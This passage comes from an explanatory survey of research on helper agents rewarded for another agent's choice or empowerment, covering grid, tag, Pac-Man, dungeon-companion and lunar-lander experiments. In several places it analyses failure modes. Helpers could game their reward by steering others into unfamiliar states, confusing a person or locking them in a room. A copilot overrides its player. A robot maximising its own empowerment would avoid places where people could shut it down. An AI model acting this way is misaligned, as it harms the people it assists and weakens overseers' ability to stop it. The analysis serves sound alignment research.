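| Cell 2 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Cell 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |

If the helped agent is in cell 1 and n = 1, the rows for the open and closed door are identical, so the helper gets no immediate reward for standing on the switch. If n = 2, the agent can reach cell 3 only by going right twice, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 with the door open. Calculating the other entries the same way gives a row of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 with the door open, and 5/9, 4/9 and 0 with it closed. Standing on the switch therefore raises discrete choice from 2 to 3 and entropic choice from 0.99 to 1.35 bits. The helper only needs to notice that the helped agent reaches more cells when the helper is in that spot, and doesn't need to know that the switch affects the door.

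The helper can fill in the second matrix only if it steps on the switch during exploration. The matrices also describe the helped agent as it behaved while the helper was watching, so they go out of date if that agent's policy changes.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation holds the helper's position fixed. Multiplying the matrix for the helper's current position by itself gives what the other agent could do if the helper stayed there for all n steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume this to keep the calculation manageable, because the conditional entropy in their definition covers every sequence of actions the helper might take. With five actions per step, there are 125 sequences for n = 3 and almost ten million for n = 10.

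The simplification leaves out any help that requires the helper to move within the n steps. For example, three rooms of four cells each could be in a row, with one switch that opens the door between the first and second rooms and another that opens the door between the second and third. The helped agent starts in the first room, and n is large enough for it to cross all three. A helper that held the first door open and then moved to the second switch could give it access to all 12 cells. But the count is 8 with the helper fixed on the first switch and 4 with the helper fixed on the second, so no starting state gets credit for the third room.

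The helper can still learn some plans of this kind, because it also values later rewards. It goes to the first switch because that gives a count of 8. Once the helped agent is in the second room, the count is 8 whichever door is open, so the helper has no reason to change switches. If the third room had six cells, the second switch would give a count of 10 at that point, and the helper would have a reason to go there. The helper can therefore learn to help in stages when each stage brings a reward soon enough, but it gets no reward in advance for help it will give later.

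Fixing the position can also give too much credit. A helper that steps on a switch on its way to somewhere else is rewarded as if the door would stay open for n steps, even if the door closes on the next step.

Yang and colleagues make a different simplification when they estimate empowerment on a grid. They repeatedly simulate three steps in which the other agents move at random, and tally where the agent of interest ends up. This accounts for the other agents' movements but not their intentions. A helper that picked among five actions at random would stay on a switch for three steps in a row less than 1% of the time, so this kind of estimate would undervalue a door that the helper intends to hold open.

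### Larger environments

Transition matrices soon become too big as the grid grows. If a state is only the helped agent's cell, a grid of 20 cells needs 20 matrices with 400 entries each, or 8,000 numbers. A grid of 100 by 100 cells needs 10,000 matrices with 100 million entries each, or a trillion numbers. Most of those entries would have to be estimated without any observations.

For larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues propose using immediate choice and estimating the helped agent's policy with a neural network. The network takes a description of the current state and returns a probability for each action the agent might take. Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the actions the agent was observed taking in each state, usually by minimising −log π̂(a | s), where π̂ is the network's estimate of the policy. This loss is large when the network gave a low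 probability to the action the agent took. The helper's reward is the entropy of the network's output. If the network gives five actions probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the reward is 1.46 bits.

This is much more efficient than using a matrix for every position, and the network can give reasonable estimates for new states that resemble ones it has encountered. It requires data on which actions the agent took, but in an environment that meets the conditions for immediate choice, an observer can infer the action from the change in state.

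A network adds another error, because its entropy can be high either when the helped agent is undecided or when the network has not learned to predict its actions. A network with little training tends to give all the actions similar probabilities, which for five actions means an entropy close to 2.32 bits, the highest possible reward. A helper that learned from such a network could get more reward by steering the other agent into unfamiliar situations, where the predictions are poor, than by giving it more freedom. More data would reduce the problem, but the helper's behaviour changes as it learns, which keeps producing new situations.

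How much this matters in practice is unclear, because Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't use the network in their larger experiments, a foraging game and a game of tag. They computed the reward directly from the helped agent's actual policy, which gives the helper exact action probabilities that no observer could get by watching. This is easy when the experimenter has a copy of the helped agent's program, but impossible when the helped agent is a person. The results from those two games can therefore show whether immediate choice is a good reward when the helper knows it exactly, but not whether a helper could learn it from observation.

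## What the choice reward achieved in foraging, tag and resource sharing

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried the choice reward on three tasks beyond the door grids. In foraging, the helper has to join the other agent at an apple; in tag, three helpers protect an agent from chasers; and in resource sharing, the helper shares supplies. The researchers conclude that their helpers can match, and in some cases outperform, agents trained explicitly to cooperate through a shared reward. The foraging and resource-sharing results support the claim that the helpers can match these agents, but the claim that they can outperform them depends on tag, where the agents trained on the shared reward had barely learned to help.

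### Foraging

Two agents move around a grid with apples on it, and they can pick an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained two agents together, giving both the same reward for each apple. They then froze one agent's policy and made that agent the one to be helped. A new helper, which got no reward for apples, learned from scratch with the helped agent's immediate choice (the entropy of its next action) as its reward.

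They also checked whether immediate choice is higher when the helped agent is doing well, by measuring the agent's average immediate choice with a partner that acted at random and with one that cooperated. It was 19.1% of the maximum with the random partner and 55.3% with the cooperative one. For an agent with five actions, that would be 0.44 and 1.28 bits, or about as much variety as choosing evenly among 1.4 and 2.4 actions.

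The difference is large and in the right direction, but its cause isn't obvious. With a cooperative partner, the agent should often be one step away from an apple, where one action is clearly best and its immediate choice should therefore be low. With the random partner, perhaps the agent spends much of its time standing at an apple and repeating the same action while it waits. Or the random partner may create situations that the agent rarely met in training, where its action probabilities mean little. Comparing two partners can't separate these explanations. Testing partners that cooperated a quarter, half or three quarters of the time would have shown whether immediate choice rises steadily with the number of apples.

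The training result is better evidence. Over five runs with different random seeds, the helped agent collected nearly as much reward with a helper trained on immediate choice as in the shared-reward baseline. In this game, the helper did not keep the other agent undecided and without apples, which is a risk of pursuing high action entropy.

The helped agent, though, had trained with a cooperative partner, so it already knew how to collect apples with one. If it had trained with a partner that never came, it would never have got an apple. Every action would then have had the same value, so its immediate choice would have been at the maximum wherever the helper stood, and the helper would have had nothing to learn from. The experiment shows that a helper can replace a good partner that the other agent is used to, but leaves open whether it could help an agent that has never had one, which is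 probably harder.

### Tag

The tag game takes place on a continuous field. Chasers get a reward for catching one fleeing agent, which gets a penalty when caught. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained both sides without helpers, froze their policies, and then added three helpers that can protect the fleeing agent by blocking the chasers. The helpers' reward was the fleeing agent's immediate choice.

| Helpers | Catches per episode | Change from no helpers |
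|---|---|---|
| None | 7.55 | |
| Three that move at random | 7.12 | −6% |
| Three trained on the shared reward | 6.94 | −8% |
| Three trained on immediate choice | 2.87 | −62% |

Immediate choice suits tag well. When no chaser is near, it hardly matters which way the fleeing agent goes, so it picks its moves fairly evenly and its immediate choice is high. When a chaser closes in from the left, one move becomes much better than the others, so the agent's immediate choice drops. In foraging, an apple that is about to vanish also lowers action entropy, but there the low entropy marks an opportunity rather than a threat. A helper that keeps the entropy high in tag will therefore keep chasers away. The signal isn't perfect, because an agent that can't escape also has no reason to prefer one direction, so its entropy can be high too.

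This also means that the helper's reward contains information about the other agent's goal. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the probabilities of two actions a and a′ satisfy

ln(π(a)/π(a′)) = β(v(a) − v(a′)),

where v is the value of an action to the agent. Anyone who knows the exact probabilities and β can work out how much better one action is than another. The helpers get only the entropy, which is a single number, but it depends on the same values. It came straight from the fleeing agent's own policy, which had already learned to avoid being caught. An agent that didn't mind being caught would move no differently with a chaser beside it, and the helpers would have no incentive to protect it.

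That is arguably how a good helper should behave, since an agent doesn't need protection from something it doesn't mind. But it means these helpers use more information about the other agent's goal than a helper that counts the cells behind a door. It also makes the method depend on the helped agent already being competent. If the fleeing agent had not yet learned to run from chasers, its action entropy would hardly change when one approached.

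The shared-reward helpers did poorly, with 6.94 catches per episode, because they failed to learn. Their reward was almost exactly what the experiment measured, the number of catches, so a helper that had fully learned to minimise catches would have scored at least as well as any other. Three helpers that moved at random prevented 0.43 catches per episode just by being on the field, and training on the shared reward prevented only 0.18 more.

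The likely cause is that the shared reward rarely changes. A helper learns from it only when a chaser catches the fleeing agent, and even then it can't easily tell which of its earlier moves would have prevented the catch, or whether another helper was to blame. Immediate choice changes at every step as the chasers approach or fall back, so a helper finds out at once whether blocking a chaser made a difference. Dense rewards like this one usually speed up learning. Franzmeyer and colleagues limited training to under 24 hours, so the shared-reward helpers might have caught up with more time.

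A more informative comparison would have used another dense reward, such as the distance between the fleeing agent and the nearest chaser. If helpers trained on that reward also cut catches to about three per episode, the advantage of immediate choice would come from its density and not from anything special about choice. Immediate choice would still have a practical advantage, because nobody had to design a reward formula for this particular game. But the fleeing agent's own training supplied much of the information that such a formula would have contained.

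The chasers were slower than in the usual version of the game, which made them easier for the helpers to block. The helpers also received a small, hand-designed penalty for leaving the field, so choice wasn't quite their only reward. The penalty didn't depend on catches and probably just sped up training.

The helpers were also invisible to the other agents, so the chasers couldn't steer around them, and because the chasers' policies were frozen, they couldn't learn to. Real opponents would do both. Invisibility also affects the reward. The fleeing agent's action probabilities can't respond to the sight of a helper, so a helper can change them only by changing something else, such as where a chaser is. A visible helper wouldn't have this restriction. For example, a robot could stand somewhere confusing, so that a person hesitates over which way to go. That would raise the person's action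 entropy, and the robot's reward would rise as if it had given the person more freedom.

### Resource sharing

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested the choice reward in an environment where nothing moves, so choice could not mean freedom of movement. The helped agent needs resources, and the helper can share them. This is closer to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument that resources are useful because they make more actions possible. Success was measured by the helped agent's failure rate, which was 0.336 with a helper that acted at random, 0.081 with one trained on the helped agent's task reward, and between 0.07 and 0.08 with helpers trained on choice.

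Both kinds of helper did about as well as the environment allows, so the slightly lower failure rates with choice don't show that choice is the better reward. The environment's rules make some failures unavoidable. In the long run even a perfect helper would have a failure rate of about 1/12, or 0.083, though a finite run can come out a little below that. The experiment does show that the choice reward can produce close to the best possible help in a setting without doors, distances or chasers, but the setting is small and was also easy for the task-reward baseline.

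### A helper with a task of its own

The helpers in all these experiments have no task of their own. A robot that works among people would usually have one, and would have to decide how much of it to give up to help others. *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) trains an agent for this situation. It describes the work on choice as related but says its own agent isn't altruistic, because the agent pursues its own goals while also considering a second agent's. The method goes back to inferring what the second agent wants, so it doesn't test the choice reward.

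The learner watches the second agent and fits values Q(s, a) that would lead a Boltzmann-rational agent to act the same way. It can then invert the Q-learning update to estimate the second agent's reward as r = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′). It assumes this reward is a sum of fixed weights for events, such as eating a pellet or opening a door. It then rescales the weights so that their absolute values have the same sum as those in its own reward function.

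For each action, the learner's reward is

w × (own reward) + (1 − w) × (other's estimated reward),

where w is between 0 and 1. An earlier method by Alamdari and colleagues fixes this weight in advance. Senadeera and colleagues compute it anew for each action:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−cρ)), with ρ = (V_other − V_own)/D.

Here V_other and V_own are the most each agent can expect to collect from the state the action leads to. D is the largest gap between these values, in either direction, across all the states the learner could have reached instead. The weight w rises when an action leaves the other agent much better off than the learner, so that the learner gives more weight to its own reward, and falls when the action leaves the other agent worse off. The constant c sets how strongly w responds, and at c = 0 both rewards always count equally.

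Senadeera and colleagues first tested this in Pac-Man. The learner plays Pac-Man, and a single ghost chases it 80% of the time and otherwise moves at random. Pac-Man gets 10 for each pellet and 100 for eating them all, and loses 500 if the ghost kills it. After eating a power pellet, it can attack the ghost for a reward of 50. In the smallest maze, the learner estimated that the ghost loses 290 when attacked. At c = 1, w averaged 0.27 for attacks, so an attack was worth about 0.27 × 50 − 0.73 × 290 = −198 to Pac-Man instead of 50. The learner also estimated that the ghost gains 28 by killing Pac-Man, but w averaged 0.86 for these deaths, and Pac-Man's own loss of 500 outweighed the ghost's gain.

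Pac-Man attacked the ghost less often and still won most games. It won more often than a Pac-Man trained only on its own reward. Senadeera and colleagues suspect this is because always avoiding the ghost is simpler to learn than sometimes avoiding it and sometimes hunting it. Some fixed weights also gave many wins and few attacks, but a designer wouldn't know in advance which ones.

The value of 0.86 is odd because, at c = 1, w can't exceed 0.73 as long as ρ stays between −1 and 1. ρ is sure to stay in that range only if the learner correctly predicts which states its actions lead to, so its predictions were probably poor just before the ghost killed it. The error happened to make Pac-Man protect itself more, but an error in the other direction would have made it more willing to die for the ghost.

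A second set of tests used a grid where each agent had its own pellets and only the learner could open a door, which reduced its reward by 1. A learner trained only on its own reward had no reason to open it. In the first layout, the second agent was locked in and couldn't reach any of its pellets. The learner estimated that opening the door was worth 10.8 to that agent. With w, the weight on the learner's own reward, at 0.29, the combined reward was 0.29 × (−1) + 0.71 × 10.8, or about 7.4. The learner opened the door and also finished its own task.

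Franzmeyer and colleagues had objected that an agent behind a closed door can't demonstrate what it wants. Here the door stays open once opened, so a learner that opens it by chance while exploring can then watch what the second agent does. If somebody had to hold the door open, the learner would have far fewer chances to watch.

In the second layout, only one of the second agent's pellets is behind the door, and that agent may be far away when the door opens. The learner's estimate for the door was −2.3, as if the second agent disliked it. The learner still opened the door, though slightly less often, because it had correctly estimated that the second agent values its pellets. With a long enough look-ahead horizon, entropic choice should be higher when the door is open in both layouts, since it depends on where the second agent could go and not on how soon that agent eats.

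Higher values of c, which gave more weight to the second agent, made the learner open the door more often but finish its own task less often. In both layouts, the learner had estimated that the second agent is worse off when the learner eats its own pellets, perhaps because the game ends once they are gone. Giving the second agent more weight therefore reduced what the learner gained from finishing its task.

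Senadeera and colleagues note that the method handles only one other agent and a fixed set of actions, and assumes that the same events matter to both agents. The rescaling step adds another assumption, because it gives an agent with mild preferences as much total weight as one with strong preferences. A learner that combined its own task with another agent's choice could skip the inference, but someone would have to make a similar decision about how many pellets one bit of the other agent's choice is worth.

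## Another agent's empowerment as the reward

Empowerment counts only the variety in an agent's future that the agent can control, whereas entropic choice also counts variety it can't control, such as where the wind blows it. Empowerment is older than the choice reward. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, as a guide for a single agent with no particular task. They noticed that chimpanzees benefit from status, people from money, and players of the board game Othello from positions that leave them many moves, and they saw one rule behind all of these, which is to keep your options open when everything else is equal.

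### The capacity of a channel

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of n actions, and the channel delivers whatever the agent senses n steps later. If the result reveals something about which actions the agent took, those actions made a difference. Mutual information measures this in bits, but its value depends on how often the agent uses each sequence. Empowerment is the highest value it can have:

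Empₙ(s) = max I(Aⁿ; Sₙ | s)

Here s is the current state, Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions, and Sₙ is the state the agent senses afterwards. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the action sequences. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from Aⁿ to Sₙ.

Suppose each action sequence has one certain result and there are k different results. Knowing the sequence then leaves no uncertainty about the result, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the result. This entropy is highest when all k results are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by adjusting how often it chooses each sequence. Empowerment is therefore log₂ k bits, or 1 bit for two results and 3 bits for eight. An agent with a hundred actions that all have the same result has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment.

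On the open grid, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which gives 2.32 bits of empowerment for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five. The agent's entropic choice over two steps was only 3.54 bits because it reached some cells more often than others, an effect that the maximum in the empowerment formula removes.

Empowerment is lower when the results of actions are uncertain. In the earlier example where each of two buttons opens its own door only nine times out of ten, empowerment is 0.53 bits. It is the same for a person who always presses the left button, because they could press the right one.

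An agent that maximises its own empowerment uses the action probabilities that achieve the maximum in the definition of empowerment only to measure how good a state is. It doesn't choose its actions with those probabilities, but moves towards states that score well. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff. It may value the option of jumping off without ever jumping. But if the ground is slippery, it will move back from the edge, because it might fall without meaning to and then have very few options.

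Klyubin and colleagues also calculated empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. Over ten steps it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or about 23 to 85 reachable cells. Cells with higher empowerment usually had a shorter average distance to the others, so an agent that might have to go anywhere would do well to wait in one of them. This gives some support for using empowerment when the goal is unknown.

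An agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. If the agent senses only the page, both actions have the same result, but if it also feels its hands, the results differ. On the grid, a box that the agent can sense and push raises its five-step empowerment from 5.93 to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can control the box's position as well as its own. If the agent can't sense the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits. A designer who wants a robot to empower a person must therefore specify what the person can sense, which affects which of the person's abilities the robot will protect.

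### Companions in a dungeon

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, took the step from an agent's own empowerment to another's. They wanted to improve the computer-controlled companions that accompany players in video games. Programmers usually write rules for these characters by hand, and the rules break down in situations that nobody planned for. Guckelsberger and colleagues' companion instead picks the action with the highest expected value of

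0.5 × (player's empowerment) + 0.3 × (transfer empowerment) + 0.2 × (companion's own empowerment).

Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, so it is high where the companion can affect the player's situation. The researchers found the weights by experiment. The companion doesn't learn. For each possible action, it simulates how the enemies and the player might respond, calculates the three kinds of empowerment in the resulting states, and averages them.

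They tested it in a simple dungeon game where the characters can walk, shoot or wait. The companion shot enemies that were about to kill the player. Any positive weight on the player's empowerment was enough to produce this behaviour, because a dead player's actions all have the same result and its empowerment is therefore zero. The companion also avoided the cells directly next to the player, where it would have been in the way, and stayed diagonal to the player. A narrow corridor reduces the companion's own options, so a companion rewarded only for those options would have stayed in its room when the player left. The companion followed the player when the weight on transfer empowerment was at least 0.3.

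One problem with the plain formula was that the companion looked only two of its own moves ahead, so it ignored an attack if the player had enough health to survive that long. The researchers fixed this by making a character's actions fail more often as its health declines. For example, a player who can step in four directions or stay put has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment at full health. At half health, half of its moves fail and leave it where it is, which reduces its empowerment to 1 bit. Every injury now reduces the player's empowerment, so the companion has a reason to prevent it.

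The other problem was that the companion tended to flee from the player, because it treated all of the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues added an assumption they call trust, under which the companion ignores player actions that would reduce its own empowerment to zero. They think a companion needs some assumption of this kind to be supportive.

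With both changes in place, the researchers had enemies threaten the player and the companion at the same time. If the player could survive a hit, the companion saved itself first and then rescued the player. If the next hit would have killed the player, the companion sacrificed itself. These are plausible ways to help, but the evidence is a few scenes that they designed and described. They report no success rates and no tests with human players.

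The method can also produce opponents. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, 2018) describes characters that increase their own empowerment and reduce the player's. Guckelsberger expects the method to give sensible behaviour in any game where progress towards a goal also brings more options and influence. Most games are like this, since players gather resources and better weapons as they advance, but players reach some goals by giving up options.

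### Empowerment in place of Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani propose a similar combination for real robots. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined three laws: a robot may not injure a person or let one come to harm, it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. A robot can't easily apply such laws, because even lawyers argue about what counts as harm. Salge and Polani suggest that the robot maximise three quantities that it can calculate without understanding language:

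| Asimov's law | Quantity the robot maximises | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm to people | Human empowerment | Person's actions to person's sensors |
| Obey orders | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Person's actions to robot's sensors |
| Protect itself | Robot empowerment | Robot's actions to robot's sensors |

They don't claim that this is a complete ethics for robots, or that it reproduces the laws exactly.

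In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. If the person is too far from the beam to reach it within the look-ahead horizon, the robot gains nothing by standing in it. A robot with a short horizon might also stop a bullet but object to an environmental law, because the law restricts what people can do now and protects them only much later.

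The match with Asimov's second law is the loosest. Transfer empowerment is high when the robot responds consistently to the person, whatever the response is. A robot that always went left when the person pointed right would score as well as one that followed the gesture. Salge and Polani answer that people could learn how the robot responds and then use their own movements to direct it.

Their transfer term measures the person's influence over the robot, whereas the one in the dungeon game rewarded the companion for having influence over the player. Salge and Polani think a robot shouldn't have an incentive to take control away from people. In their example, a robot shuts down whenever someone comes too close. The robot's own empowerment drops near a person, who could disable it by stepping forward, so a robot that maximised only its own empowerment would avoid places where someone could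 stop it. But human-to-robot transfer empowerment rises near the person, because the person's steps determine whether the robot can move.

Combining the three quantities requires weights, as it did for the companion. A strict ranking like Asimov's would not work, because almost every action changes human empowerment slightly, so the robot would never consider the other two. Salge and Polani argue that people build robots to extend their own options. They conjecture, but did not test, that a robot that maximised human empowerment over a long enough horizon would also keep itself working and stay responsive, without separate terms for either.

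The usual definition of empowerment assumes that an agent commits to all n actions in advance. Suppose two buttons open two different doors, and labels show which button opens which door, a pairing that is set at random. A person who reads the labels before pressing a button can open whichever door they like, which is 1 bit of control. But a plan made before the pairing is set, such as "press the left button", opens either door with equal probability, so the formula gives 0. This matters for a helper because much of what people can do depends on reacting to others.

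### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method and tested it with people, which they believe nobody had done before. The helper's reward is

R = R_original + c × (estimated empowerment of the person),

where c is a weight that the designer sets. R_original is meant for general requirements that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions.

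The method estimates the person's empowerment in a state by simulating many runs, called rollouts, from that state with different actions. On a grid, the helper runs 1,000 rollouts, counts the different arrangements of person and blocks in which they end, and takes the logarithm of that count. When each action has only one possible result, this is the log₂ k formula from above, except that the rollouts may miss some arrangements.

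Counting states doesn't work in a continuous space. Other methods can approximate empowerment in such spaces, but Du and colleagues considered them too slow for a helper that learns while a person is playing. They use the variance of the rollouts' final states as a proxy. The farther apart the rollouts end, the more reward the helper gets. For a simulated pendulum, both the proxy and true empowerment are highest when the pendulum is upright.

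Variance is a crude substitute for empowerment. If all end positions are equally likely, two positions ten metres apart have a variance of 25, while eleven spaced evenly over the same ten metres have a variance of 10. Yet an agent that can choose among eleven positions has far more control. Variance also includes differences between rollouts that are caused by chance rather than by actions, so strong wind would increase it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise is low and the same everywhere.

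Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in the two grid layouts described earlier, where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. They tested each helper in 100 trials per layout, and the step counts in the table are averages over the trials where the person succeeded.

| Helper | Person in corner: success, steps | Person in centre: success, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.91 |
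| Infers goal from two candidates, one correct | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Treats every cell as a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Maximises the variance proxy | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |

Goal inference is better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. It succeeds just as often as empowerment, and in the centre layout the person needs about half as many steps. When the list is wrong or too long, empowerment is much more reliable, particularly in the centre layout. The low average of 2.27 steps for the longest list excludes the half of the trials in which the person never arrived.

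Goal inference failed when the helper left a block on the true goal. A helper that maximised empowerment would move that block, since it limits where the person can go. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by switching to empowerment when the person gets stuck. A better goal-inference helper might also have solved the problem by recognising that a person who keeps waiting next to a block probably wants whatever is under it.

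### A lander with two pilots

The test with people used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The helper is a copilot that receives the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags' location. It passes on the player's input unless it estimates that another action would be better by more than a set margin.

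The copilot had an external reward that depended on landing successfully at the flags. Empowerment was added as a bonus with a weight of 0.001, which Du and colleagues chose after trying values from 0.00001 to 10. To estimate empowerment in each state, they ran ten random rollouts and computed the variance of the craft's final positions. Since the player and the copilot control the same craft, the bonus measures how much control they have together.

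They first tried the copilots with four flawed simulated pilots. The table gives each pilot's percentage of successful landings with its best copilot.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
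| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped three of the four pilots and made almost no difference to the fourth. The pilot that took wrong actions landed less often with the ordinary copilot than alone, but almost three times as often with the bonus.

After 25 rounds of practice, twenty people then played 50 rounds with each kind of copilot. They didn't know how the copilots differed, and the researchers varied which copilot came first. Both copilots had already trained with the pilot that repeats its actions, and they kept learning as the person played. The average success rate was 17% without the bonus and 33% with it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

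The players' own ratings are less clear. On a scale from 1 to 7, they agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 compared with 5.55). They also rated their control higher with it (4.7 compared with 3.6), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The ratings therefore leave it uncertain whether players felt more in control, although giving people control is the method's purpose. According to players' comments, the copilot kept the craft slow and steady but left them less control over the side thrusters. They apparently thought this was worthwhile, since the most common answer was a strong preference for the copilot with the bonus.

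Du and colleagues' copilot learned to stabilise the craft without being programmed to, because a steady craft well above the ground can still go in many directions, whereas one about to crash will end up in much the same place whatever anyone does. But a craft that has landed can't go anywhere, so landing reduces empowerment even though it is the player's goal. When the weight on the empowerment bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

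The two experiments therefore support different claims. The grid experiment shows that empowerment can be enough as the only reward, but it used a simulated person and a layout where removing obstacles is nearly always useful. The lander experiment shows that real people do better when a copilot that already has a task reward also gets a small bonus for increasing their control.

### Control compared with variety

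Franzmeyer and colleagues relate empowerment to entropic choice by dropping the maximum. If the probabilities of the action sequences are those of the agent's own policy, the mutual information is

I(Aⁿ; Sₙ | s) = ECₙ(s) − H(Sₙ | Aⁿ, s).

Effective empowerment is entropic choice minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Franzmeyer and colleagues call it "empowerment", but "effective empowerment" is a better name because it describes the control an agent exercises under its own policy rather than the most control it could have. If each action has only one possible result, the subtracted term is 0 and effective empowerment equals entropic choice.

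Four cases show how far the measures can differ. The look-ahead horizon is two steps in each.

| Situation | Entropic choice (bits) | Uncertainty left once the actions are known | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind puts the agent in one of four cells at random, whatever it does | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| At each step, agent can only choose left or right, and does so evenly; wind adds up or down at random | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
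| Agent wanders evenly over open ground | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Agent walks a fixed route over open ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.70 |

Suppose a helper can either leave an agent on its fixed route or push it into the wind of the first case. Pushing would raise the agent's entropic choice from 0 to 2 bits but lower its empowerment from 3.70 bits to 0, so a helper trained on entropic choice would push and one trained on empowerment would not. If something blocked the fixed route, the helper trained on entropic choice would have no reason to clear it as long as the agent's behaviour stayed predictable. The helper trained on empowerment would have a reason, but it would have just as much reason to clear paths the agent would never use.

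In a deterministic environment, empowerment is closer to discrete choice than to entropic choice. It equals the logarithm of discrete choice as long as the agent gives every action a nonzero probability, which the agent on the fixed route doesn't.

When the horizon is longer than one step, effective empowerment can be positive even if the agent's actions don't affect the outcome. Suppose the wind blows an agent left or right at random, and the agent then raises the hand on that side. Its actions and its final position share 1 bit of information, even though the wind alone determined the position. As Klyubin and colleagues note, mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish cause from effect. Their definition avoids the problem by assuming that the agent picks its actions without reacting to what happens along the way.

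The measures also require different information about the helped agent. For discrete and entropic choice, the helper needs a record of where the agent went from each state and what the helper was doing at the time. For immediate choice, it needs the probabilities of the agent's next action. To calculate empowerment, it must know every action the agent could take, what the agent can perceive, and what would follow from each sequence of actions, including sequences the agent never tries, which the helper can't learn about just by watching.

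For this reason, Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that empowerment requires access to a simulator and can't be estimated from observation alone. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) later estimated effective empowerment from recorded interaction. A robot can also learn its own model of what actions lead to, as Salge and Polani suggest, but the model will be poor at first. Its uncertainty has the same effect as wind and makes the person's empowerment look lower than it is, so the robot would tend to steer people away from situations it doesn't yet understand. Immediate choice has the opposite error, because a badly trained network overestimates how much choice there is in unfamiliar situations.

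## Learning the empowerment reward from interaction

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) estimate a person's empowerment without the simulator that Du and colleagues needed. Their helper learns from recordings of what it and the person did and what happened afterwards. The recordings contain only the actions the person chose, so the helper maximises effective empowerment, the mutual information under the person's own policy.

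### One action and a random later moment

Let sₜ be the state at time t, aₜ the person's action, and s⁺ the state K steps later. K is random: it is 1 with probability 1 − γ, 2 with probability (1 − γ)γ, and so on. With γ = 0.9, s⁺ is ten steps away on average. The helper looks for the policy that maximises

E[I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …], where Iₜ = I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ).

Each term measures how much one action reveals about the later state. Klyubin and colleagues' formula instead covers a whole sequence of n actions.

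This change matters when people can undo their choices. Suppose someone picks one of two rooms at every step, each with probability ½, and γ = 0.9. The state s⁺ is the next state only 10% of the time. Otherwise the person has chosen again since, so s⁺ matches the original choice only by chance. Overall it matches 55% of the time, which gives 0.007 bits per action, or 0.07 bits for the discounted sum. If the helper instead locks the door after the first choice, that choice determines every later state and contributes 1 bit. Later actions add nothing, so the sum is 1 bit, and the helper scores about fourteen times as much for locking the person in. Empowerment over a sequence of actions would be low in the locked room, since the person can't do anything there.

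### Learning what follows from an action

The helper never calculates these probabilities directly. It trains three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of 100 numbers called a representation:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the current state together with the helper's action a_R and the person's action a_H.
- φ′(s, a_R) represents the same situation without the person's action.
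- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The match between a situation and a later state gets a score, the inner product of their representations (multiply the first number in one list by the first in the other, do the same for the rest, and add up the results). Training is a matching exercise. The program takes N recorded moments and the N later states that followed them, and adjusts the networks so that each moment scores higher with its own later state than with the other N − 1. For the first network, it maximises the average of

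log( e^(φᵢ·ψᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(φᵢ·ψⱼ) ),

plus a matching term that starts from the later state and looks for the right moment. φ′ gets the same training. This is contrastive learning, because the networks learn by comparing true pairs with false ones.

After enough training, and apart from a constant, φ·ψ equals the logarithm of P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H)/P(s⁺), and φ′·ψ equals the logarithm of P(s⁺ | s, a_R)/P(s⁺). The helper's reward is the difference between the two scores:

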